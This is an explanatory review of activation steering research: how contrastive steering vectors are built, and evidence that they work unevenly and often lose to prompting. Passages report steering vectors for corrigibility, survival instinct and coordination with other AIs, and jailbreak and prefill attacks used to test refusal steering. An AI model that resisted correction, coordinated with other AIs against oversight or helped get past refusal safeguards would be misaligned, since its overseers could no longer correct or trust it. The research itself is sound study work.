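# How proponents of activation steering answered evidence that it is unreliable and loses to prompting

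## Activation steering and the claims first made for it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the weights set by training. In the simplest version, a researcher works out one list of numbers, a steering vector, and adds it at one point in the model each time the model produces a piece of text. Four papers from 2023 set out the technique in roughly its present form but made different claims for it, and later evidence weakened some of those claims much more than others.

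### How a steering vector works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{(output of layer } l\text{)}$$

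This running total is the residual stream, and every token has its own. Inside a layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a second module then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into probabilities for the next token. All these intermediate numbers are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the input.

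Since the layers work by adding to the stream, an outsider can add to it as well:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The usual recipe for $v$ comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (Many later papers cite the same work under the name Rimsky.) For contrastive activation addition, or CAA, they took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. One question, for instance, asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending in the letter of each answer, recorded the activation at that letter, and averaged the differences:

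$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of questions, $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two answer letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. Both runs contain the same question, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what the question contributes. Averaging over $D$ reduces the effect of quirks in single questions.

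In an invented example of the arithmetic, a model's residual stream holds only three numbers, and the behaviour is agreeing with whatever the user says.

| | Agreeing answer | Disagreeing answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 2) | (3, −1, 1) |
| Question 2 | (2, 5, 0) | (1, 4, −1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Mean | (3, 3, 1.5) | (1, 3, 0.5) | (2, 0, 1) |

So $v = (2, 0, 1)$. The middle number is 0 because it differed in opposite directions within the pairs, and the differences cancelled. Suppose the rest of this model adds the first and third numbers, subtracts 3 to get a score, and puts the score through a logistic curve to get the probability of agreeing (a score of 0 means 50%). A new prompt with $h = (1, 4, 1)$ scores −1, which is a 27% chance of agreement. Adding $v$ at strength 1 gives (3, 4, 2), which scores 2, or 88%. Subtracting it gives (−1, 4, 0), which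 scores −4, or about 2%.

A different prompt might start at (4, 0, 1), which scores 2 before steering, and the same addition takes it from 88% to 99%. The vector added does not depend on how much of the behaviour was already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection to CAA, arguing that the steering strength alone may not determine how the steered model behaves.

The toy model also assumes that later layers respond to the same direction in the same way on every prompt, which may not be true of real models. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that real networks represent features as directions in activation space, and that the direction for a feature such as love as against hate stays roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. If that is false for some behaviour, there is no particular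 reason to expect a single fixed vector to work on it.

### The rival methods

Prompting, the alternative to activation steering that takes the fewest resources, steers a model through text in its context. The text can be an instruction, often in a system prompt placed before the conversation, or a set of worked examples. Using worked examples is called few-shot prompting, or many-shot prompting when there are hundreds of them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small low-rank matrices to add to them.

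Steering requires access to a model's internals, which Turner and colleagues conceded that commercial interfaces generally do not give. Prompting does not need this access, and they granted that it is also more flexible and takes even fewer resources than their method. Unlike a prompt, a steering vector takes up no room in the context, and its strength, $\alpha$, can be set to any value, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not. Proponents also said that steering needed less computation than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and under five minutes on one processor to make a vector.

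Steering belongs to a wider family of techniques called representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines these as techniques that manipulate a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to some concept. Besides contrast pairs, researchers can find representations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to split each activation into a few features from a large learnt set. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. With contrast pairs, researchers choose a concept and then compute its direction, whereas with an SAE they start with the directions and have to work out what each one stands for by looking at the inputs and outputs that go with it.

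### What the papers of 2023 claimed

Researchers were adding vectors to networks before they steered language models this way. By 2016 they had found a direction in image-generating models that put smiles on faces. The main papers on language models came out within about six months. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) appeared in June, followed by Turner and colleagues' paper in August, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) in October, and CAA in December.

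| Paper | Models steered | Source of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B and two instruction-tuned descendants, Alpaca and Vicuna | Mean difference between true and false answers, applied to 48 selected attention heads |
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, LLaMA-1; OPT and LLaMA-3 in the 2024 revision | Difference between one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" |
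| Zou and colleagues | LLaMA-2-Chat, 7B and 13B, in the main honesty test | A fixed "reading vector", or a "contrast vector" computed afresh for each input |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | Mean difference over a dataset of question pairs |

All four papers claimed that steering can change a model's behavior, and the evidence for this was good. Li and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and scored models by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Steering raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA-7B, the mean-difference direction raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2%, so the gain depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model. Turner and colleagues got GPT-2-XL to mention weddings in over 90% of completions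 when steering at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

The claims were sometimes stronger than the results, though. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that CAA consistently steers multiple-choice answers for all seven behaviours they tested, including corrigibility (accepting correction), refusal and sycophancy. But in their results for the 13B model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. They also reported minimal harm to general ability. On a two-option version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, subtracting the hallucination vector cut the average probability of the right answer from 0.63 to 0.57. Since guessing gets 0.50, the model lost nearly half of its margin over chance. Most of the other vectors lowered the probability less, and some did not lower it at all.

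Proponents also claimed that steering needs very little data. Turner and colleagues claimed that a single pair of prompts was enough, Li and colleagues as few as 40 samples, and Zou and colleagues typically 5 to 128 stimuli for finding a reading vector. The claim holds up reasonably well for truthfulness. LLaMA-7B scored about as high with directions from 5% of the TruthfulQA questions (43.5%) as with directions from half of them (42.3%), although the two tests used different protocols. The claim looks weaker for a single pair. Turner and colleagues reported some failures, including a "Love" vector that did nothing until they subtracted "Hate" from it. Panickssery and colleagues wrote that the one-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours and was not robust to different prompts, and gave this as their reason for averaging over hundreds of pairs. Unreliability was therefore reported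 within the founding year, but as a flaw in one method that a better method would fix.

Then there is the claim that steering adds something on top of prompting and fine-tuning. This is the main comparative claim for CAA. Panickssery and colleagues wrote system prompts that told Llama 2 13B Chat to show each behaviour, and then added the vector as well:

| Behaviour | No prompt, no vector | Vector only | Prompt only | Both |
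|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The figures are average probabilities of the answer that shows the behaviour, over 50 held-out questions. Combining the vector with the prompt beat the prompt alone on five of the seven behaviours, often by a lot. The vector alone beat the prompt alone on four behaviours and lost on three. Adding CAA to fine-tuning gave less consistent gains. In open-ended answers from the 7B model, CAA pushed the behaviour further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours. Li and colleagues found that adding steering to few-shot prompting raised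 the score slightly, from 49.5% to 51.4%.

The strength of this evidence depends on how good the rival methods were. Panickssery and colleagues tried several system prompts and few-shot set-ups, but noted that searching all possible prompts is hard, and they did not optimise the fine-tuning settings. They wrote that better prompts might do better, but that the need to search for them shows CAA is more reliable. That argument is weak because a steering vector also needs a search, over layers and then over strengths.

 

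The strongest claim, that steering beats the alternatives, had the least support. Li and colleagues did not claim that steering beats prompting. When both methods used the same 5% of the questions, few-shot prompting scored 49.5% and steering alone scored 43.5%. Steering did beat their fine-tuned model, which scored 36.1%.

Zou and colleagues came closer to claiming that steering beats prompting. They reported that telling LLaMA-2-Chat to be more truthful did not help on TruthfulQA, and that their own methods outperformed all earlier ones, with a gain of 18.1 percentage points. That gain, from 35.9% to 54.0% on the 13B model, came from the contrast vector. This method runs every input through the model under two opposed instructions, one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful answer, and steers with the difference. It takes more than three times the computation and is much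 more involved than adding one fixed vector. The fixed reading vector reached 42.4%. The paper also reports outperforming few-shot prompting, but it did so by reading the right answer off the activations, without steering.

The clearest statement that steering outperforms prompting is in the 2024 revision of the paper by Turner and colleagues, so it may have come after the founding year. The paper's prompting baseline was weak. On a test of toxic completions, OPT scored 0.134 with no intervention, 0.112 with steering and 0.200 with prompting, so the prompt made its output more toxic. The toxicity and sentiment results for LLaMA-3, the newer model, include no prompted score. In an earlier style of comparison, on GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues tested the wedding vector against putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. Both made wedding-related text easier for the model to predict,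 by about the same amount, but the added word made unrelated text 13% harder to predict and the vector did not. Steering therefore had a real advantage in side effects, though only over a one-word prompt.

The idea that steering tends to outperform other methods persisted despite these caveats. In 2025, Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers and concluded that representation engineering tends to control behaviour more effectively than prompting or fine-tuning. That conclusion depends on the quality of the baselines in the papers they reviewed.

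From 2024 on, other researchers found that steering vectors work unevenly across inputs and that a written instruction often steers better. Some proponents responded by narrowing the claim, defending steering only for certain behaviours or as an addition to prompting. Some introduced a new method and argued that the bad results came from crude vectors such as the plain mean difference. Others made a testable prediction by naming a task they expected steering, but not prompting, to be able to do.

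## Evidence that steering vectors work unevenly

Panickssery and colleagues reported their CAA results as averages over 50 questions. An average can rise even if the vector does nothing on some questions and backfires on others. This matters for controlling a model in use, because a user sees only the answer to the question they asked. From 2024 on, several groups examined the variation behind these averages. They found that steering works well for some behaviours and badly for others, and that the usual tests made it hard to tell which. Most did not conclude that steering fails.

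### Steering one input at a time

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied the CAA method to 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most of the datasets came from Model-Written Evaluations, for which a language model wrote 1,000 questions to test for each trait, such as an interest in science, a belief in utilitarianism or a desire to avoid being shut down. They used 40% of each dataset to make the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat, which the CAA paper had also used, and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which differs from it in size, architecture and training data.

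Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Tan and colleagues measured the model's propensity for a behaviour on one question as a difference between two logits:

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other letter. If $m$ is 0, the model is equally likely to give either answer. They measured $m$ at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. Because the seven strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the usual formula for the slope reduces to

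$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} \alpha_i\, m(\alpha_i)$$

A steerability of 2 means that each extra unit of strength adds about 2 to $m$. If $s$ is negative for an input, the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it was supposed to encourage, and Tan and colleagues called such inputs anti-steerable.

An invented dataset of six questions, with three strengths instead of seven, shows how an average can hide them:

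| Question | $m$ at strength −1 | $m$ at strength 0 | $m$ at strength 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The vector moved half of the questions in the wrong direction. Mean steerability is positive, at 1.5, only because the other half moved three to five times as far in the right direction. The average chance of the behaviour also rises, from 60% without steering to 74% at strength 1. That gain is within the range that Panickssery and colleagues reported, so the averages alone would not reveal the failures.

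For every behaviour they tested, Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely across inputs and was negative for some, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable in this way.

That count treats a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −3, so a dataset could have many anti-steerable inputs simply because the vector barely affects it. Weak effects cannot fully explain the count, though, because on the datasets with low median steerability, the inputs often fell into two separate clusters, and in some cases one whole cluster was negative. The questions about preferring immediate rewards split in this way. On the questions about accepting a change to a neutral goal, most inputs were close to a high median. Steering works for that behaviour, although the strength of the effect still varies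 a good deal from question to question.

Poor choices of layer or steering strength do not seem to explain the failures. Tan and colleagues searched again for the best layer on the worst-performing datasets, and for almost all of them found the layer they had already used. Changing the range of strengths did not alter the overall pattern. They left open whether the datasets were too small or too poor in quality, or whether the model has no single direction for some of these behaviours.

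Another possible cause is the wording of the examples used to make the vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for making vectors. All seven gave a positive effect on average, but, consistent with the main finding of 2024, the effect varied widely across inputs and was often the opposite of the one intended. Rewording the prompts did not fix the problem, and no type clearly beat the others. Braun and colleagues also found that the geometry of the training activations helps predict which behaviours will steer well.

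### Sensitivity to the answer letter

Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors had picked up features of the test format along with the behaviour. To check, they split each dataset by whether the answer showing the behaviour was option A or B and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", by whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". A vector that captured only the behaviour would have the same average steerability in every group.

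How well a vector worked often depended on which letter or word marked the matching answer. The vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when that answer was B, while a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. Neither letter had a clear advantage across datasets, but models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These differences appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the data they used to make the vectors.

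Language models are known to favour certain answer positions, and researchers can correct for that by adding a constant to the scores. This correction does not change steerability, which is the slope of the fitted line, because adding the same constant to $m$ at every strength only moves the line up or down.

This bias explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. A vector that responds to "Yes" or to the letter B has partly failed to isolate the intended behavior, which counts against CAA. But ordinary conversation has no answer letters, so some of the unreliability might come from the test and disappear in real use. Tan and colleagues could not settle this because they tested only multiple-choice questions.

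### Changing the prompt or the model

A developer who makes a vector under one system prompt will probably want to use it under others. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding a sentence to the system prompt or the user's message. For the belief that no human is watching, for example, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans", or the same sentence with "not". They then applied a vector made under the ordinary prompt.

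The vectors still worked fairly well when the prompts changed. Datasets that were easy to steer with the ordinary prompt mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means an identical ordering. On average, steering was somewhat weaker with the changed prompts, especially for Qwen, and it failed for several behaviours. So a vector's performance in one setting is a useful but imperfect guide to its performance in another.

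The vectors also tended to transfer less well to new prompts that had themselves shifted the model's behaviour. The correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen), but Tan and colleagues still saw it as a problem because steering is often meant to make a model do something it normally would not.

Tan and colleagues also found that datasets that were more steerable in Llama tended to be more steerable in Qwen. The rank correlation was 0.769 under the ordinary prompt and 0.586 under changed prompts, and additional runs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b also gave high correlations. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not of the model. This could mean that some behaviours suit steering and others do not, or just that some sets of questions are better made than others. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations because each behaviour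 had only one dataset. Either way, the result gives some hope of predicting where steering will succeed.

### From multiple choice to free text

Tan and colleagues defended multiple-choice tests by citing earlier papers, which had found that the results generally agreed with open-ended answers. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, gave an example in which the two disagreed. They added the CAA vector for corrigibility to Llama 2 7B Chat while a system prompt told the model never to let its user change it, and asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose to authorise the change when the question came with two lettered options, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

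This is only one example, but it shows why a multiple-choice score alone is weak evidence about how a steered model behaves in conversation. Pres and colleagues wanted evaluations to use open-ended contexts, account for the model's confidence, allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

Their example about confidence shows a test making steering look worse than it is, because a single sampled answer hid the vector's large effect. They steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. They also began its reply with words that favoured patience. The model chose to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But just before making that choice, it had given a probability of 0.39 to "latter" and 0.39 to "immediate", with another 0.16 on "shorter" and "short". None of the unsteered model's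 ten most likely words was short-term.

For a more systematic test, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the behaviour and one going against it. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each text. The table covers the quarter of each group on which the unsteered model leaned most strongly against the wanted behaviour. Both numbers are positive when steering works well.

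| Intervention | Rise for text showing the wanted behaviour | Fall for text opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method, towards truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, towards corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, towards short-term thinking | −0.02 | 0.05 |

These numbers are differences in rescaled log-likelihoods, so it is hard to say how large an effect of 0.08 is. But their signs show that the method from Li and colleagues worked as intended, while the CAA vector for short-term thinking lowered the likelihood of both kinds of text, including the text it should have promoted. Pres and colleagues concluded that earlier reports may have overstated how well these methods work and that success depends on the behaviour.

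Their test is not quite open-ended either, since the steered model did not write the text. Pres and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4's continuations may be unlike anything Llama would produce. They also ran every CAA vector at the same layer and strength, so some might have done better with other settings. The results are a good reason to distrust multiple-choice scores, but they do not show how often those scores are misleading.

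### Other steering methods

CAA is only one way to make a steering vector, so its failures might not apply to other kinds. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, tested two other kinds on Llama 2 7B. Both are meant to replace the worked examples in a few-shot prompt.

In-context vectors are closely related to CAA, but researchers add them at every layer. To build a function vector, researchers find the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer in a few-shot prompt (20 heads in this case), add up their average outputs and insert the sum at one layer.

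Function vectors and in-context vectors each worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. Function vectors did best on tasks with a precise answer, such as giving a country's capital or an antonym. On capitalising a word, they raised accuracy from 28.8% to 97.1%. In-context vectors reached 66.5% on that task, but only after Brumley and colleagues changed the format of the examples. With the original format, they scored 25.9%, slightly below the unsteered model.

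The ranking of the two methods reversed for changes of tone. The unsteered model answered a negative review with positive text 23.8% of the time, and function vectors lowered this to 15.4%. One version of the in-context vectors raised it to 86.5%, but it made the text far more repetitive, and Brumley and colleagues had excluded the most garbled outputs from the score. Another version kept the text more fluent but steered less strongly, and its success depended heavily on which examples went into the vector.

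Some of these failures were due to tuning. Inserting function vectors at two middle layers, instead of one earlier layer, improved their performance on the tone tasks by up to 21%. Brumley and colleagues had also tuned the strength of in-context vectors but not of function vectors, because changing the strength of function vectors had produced incoherent text. The study covered six tasks and essentially one model, so it is more useful as a warning against generalising from the task that suits a method best than as a ranking of the methods.

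A much larger study came from Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*. They tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. None of the three is CAA:

- DoLa adds no vector at all. It compares the model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours the words whose probability has grown.
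- Function vectors are the same method that Brumley and colleagues tested.
- Task vectors replace the activation at one layer with an activation recorded while the model reads worked examples.

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten of the models. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family, and it did help there. Llama 7B's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 26% to 32%. Among the other nine models, only Pythia improved notably, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. The team also found that the original scoring had favoured longer answers, which inflated DoLa's reported gains.

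They tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 word-pair tasks, such as translation and past tenses. They compared the steered model's accuracy with no worked examples to the unsteered model's accuracy with five. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
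| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous, because Da Silva and colleagues counted the best result from a search over every layer and, in the middle row, over many strengths and numbers of heads as well. Even so, function vectors recovered 90% of the five-example accuracy in only about half of the cases. The best settings differed greatly between models. On naming capitals, GPT-J needed two attention heads to come close to its best score, whereas a Mistral model needed 128 before the vector had any real effect. Da Silva and colleagues looked for causes in model architecture and training stages but found no clear explanation. Task vectors did work reasonably well on all seven of the tested models that had at least 13 billion parameters.

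The recovery rates are weak evidence about CAA, because making a model translate a word without examples is a different task from making it less sycophantic. The warning about small samples of models does apply to CAA. The CAA paper steered two sizes of one model, Llama 2, and a method can look good on one model family and do nothing for most others, as DoLa did. The direct evidence about CAA is more favourable on this point. Tan and colleagues could use a single layer per model for nearly all their datasets, and the same behaviours tended to be steerable in all four models they compared.

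### The cost to general ability

Even when a vector has the intended effect, it may damage the model's other abilities. Panickssery and colleagues had measured this mainly with multiple-choice questions, which do not show whether the model can still write a good answer. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) instead used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on topics such as coding, mathematics and roleplay, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

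They steered Llama-2-chat-7b towards refusing harmful requests, then attacked it with jailbreaks and prefill attacks. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. For comparison, they tried two system prompts that urged caution, and a LoRA fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary conversations and the data they had used to make the vector.

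| Intervention | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Prefill attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering, strength 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steering, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Cautious system prompt, version 1 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Cautious system prompt, version 2 | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
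| LoRA | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

At low strengths, steering had little effect on either jailbreaks or the MT-Bench score. At strength 0.75, it cut successful jailbreaks only from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the MT-Bench score fell by almost two points. Stickland and colleagues estimated that losing one point is, in some cases, roughly equivalent to halving the computation used to train the model.

The cautious prompts reduced capability even more, because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Large capability losses are therefore not unique to steering. The prompts blocked more jailbreaks than any of the vectors, though they were less effective against prefill attacks. LoRA had the best overall trade-off, with fewer successful jailbreaks than steering at any strength and almost no loss on MT-Bench.

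The loss of fluency also makes it harder to compare results across papers, since a high enough steering strength can raise a behaviour score while ruining the text. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a metric that accounts for both how well steering brings out a concept and how much fluency is lost. They found truthfulness fairly easy to steer, while humour and appropriateness remained difficult to bring out or needed a lot of tuning. Earlier work had focused mainly on truthfulness, which may be part of why steering had looked so dependable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) still lists worse text at high strengths among the method's limitations, along with inconsistent effects and weak generalisation to new prompts.

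Stickland and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the loss in performance. One was conditional steering, which applies the vector only to inputs that a classifier flags as unsafe. Their better classifier labelled every MT-Bench question safe, so the model answered them all without steering. The model became only slightly easier to attack. The other method was to train the model beforehand so that, on harmless requests, its steered output stayed close to its unsteered output. At strength 0.5 the trained model scored 6.43 on MT-Bench, up from 6.05, and jailbreaks succeeded 17.7% of the time instead of 19.3%. At strength 0.75 it still scored only 5.17. This training also gives up one of steering's original attractions, that it leaves the weights unchanged. Stickland and colleagues recommended steering as a useful addition to LoRA fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

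## Evidence that prompting steers better

Steering's uneven results matter more if another method is more dependable. The 2023 papers compared steering with prompting, but on few behaviours and often against weak prompts. From 2025 on, researchers ran broader comparisons with stronger prompts, and in the largest, prompting beat every steering method. Steering did better in one later study, on models that their developers had trained not to answer.

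### How AxBench compares methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on how well they get a model to work a given concept into its answers. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google. Wu and colleagues steered the smaller model at layers 10 and 20 and the larger one at layers 20 and 31, with 500 concepts for each of these layers.

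The concepts came from a public list of SAE features for the Gemma models. Another language model had labelled each feature by describing the text that activates it. Typical labels are "Biographical information about a person", "Layout attributes in a UI design context" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Most are topics or kinds of text, and few resemble the traits that CAA was built for, such as sycophancy.

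Each concept had 144 training examples. For half of them, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered ordinary instructions and worked the concept into its answers. The other half were Gemma's answers to unrelated instructions. The fine-tuning methods used only the half that contained the concept.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the steering prompts. Wu and colleagues gave it the concept and asked for a prompt, with worked examples if useful, that would make a model refer to the concept even where the reference seemed out of place. They put this prompt before each test instruction. This is a much stronger baseline than the single word that Turner and colleagues had put before each sentence, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompt in one attempt, with no search for a better wording.

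Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of the steering methods for each concept. They drew 10 instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests, and generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it incorporates the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

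$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, whereas the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 would be 1.33. A method therefore can't make up for garbled text by mentioning the concept constantly.

The three ratings can combine into a score of only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no answer can score between 0 and 1, a method that averages 0.24 must have scored zero on at least 76% of its answers.

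### The steering scores

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
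| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

Prompting is not applied at a particular layer, so its scores for the same model differ between columns mainly because each column covers a different set of concepts. Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, and only on the smaller model.

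Difference in means, the AxBench method closest to CAA, scored about a quarter as much as prompting on average. Even at the steering strength chosen for each concept, at least three-quarters of its answers failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. The comparison with CAA is inexact because CAA's paired runs share a question, while AxBench's examples with and without the concept answer different instructions. AxBench's vector can therefore also pick up differences between the instructions.

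Prompting was also far from perfect. On the smaller model, its averages imply that more than a quarter of the prompted answers scored zero. It had no clear lead over LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method, and ReFT-r1 came fairly close at layer 10. Prompting had a clearer lead on the larger model, where its score was about 50% higher than on the smaller one, while ReFT-r1's score at its better layer stayed level.

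LoReFT came second. Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small edits to the activations at several layers, so under a broad definition it is a form of activation steering. Only the simpler and more familiar method of adding one vector at one layer clearly lost.

SAEs did badly even though the concepts came from labels on their own features. This may be partly because of the labels. Wu and colleagues noted that automatic labelling favours features tied to particular words and misses more abstract ones, so a feature may not do what its label suggests. They tried using the training examples to pick a better feature for each concept, but the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Another common way of steering with SAEs, which fixes a feature at a chosen value instead of adding its direction, scored only 0.088.

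Across all the methods, raising the steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction. In one published example, Gemma-2-9B had to explain natural selection while ReFT-r1 steered it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At a strength of 0.2, the model wrote about children in a playground, and the judge found no trace of the concept. At 1.0, it described birds in a sunlit meadow and tied them loosely to evolution. At 1.2, it wrote fluently about picnics and laughter but did not discuss natural selection. The range of usable strengths can be narrow, and it differs between concepts.

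### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues did not present their results as a case against steering. In the same paper they proposed ReFT-r1, a new way of making a steering vector, which scored more than twice as high as the difference in means.

ReFT-r1 trains one vector $w$ to detect a concept and to produce it. For detection, it measures how far each token's activation points along $w$, counting negative values as zero:

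$$d_j = \max(0,\; h_j \cdot w)$$

During training, it takes the average of the $k$ largest of these values in the text and adds $w$ to every token's activation in that proportion:

$$h_i' = h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} d_j\right) w$$

Training adjusts $w$ so that this edit makes the example answers containing the concept more probable. It also penalises detection values outside the top $k$, which pushes $w$ to respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. After training, ReFT-r1 steers like CAA, with a fixed vector and a fixed strength. The data for one concept cost less than a cent to make.

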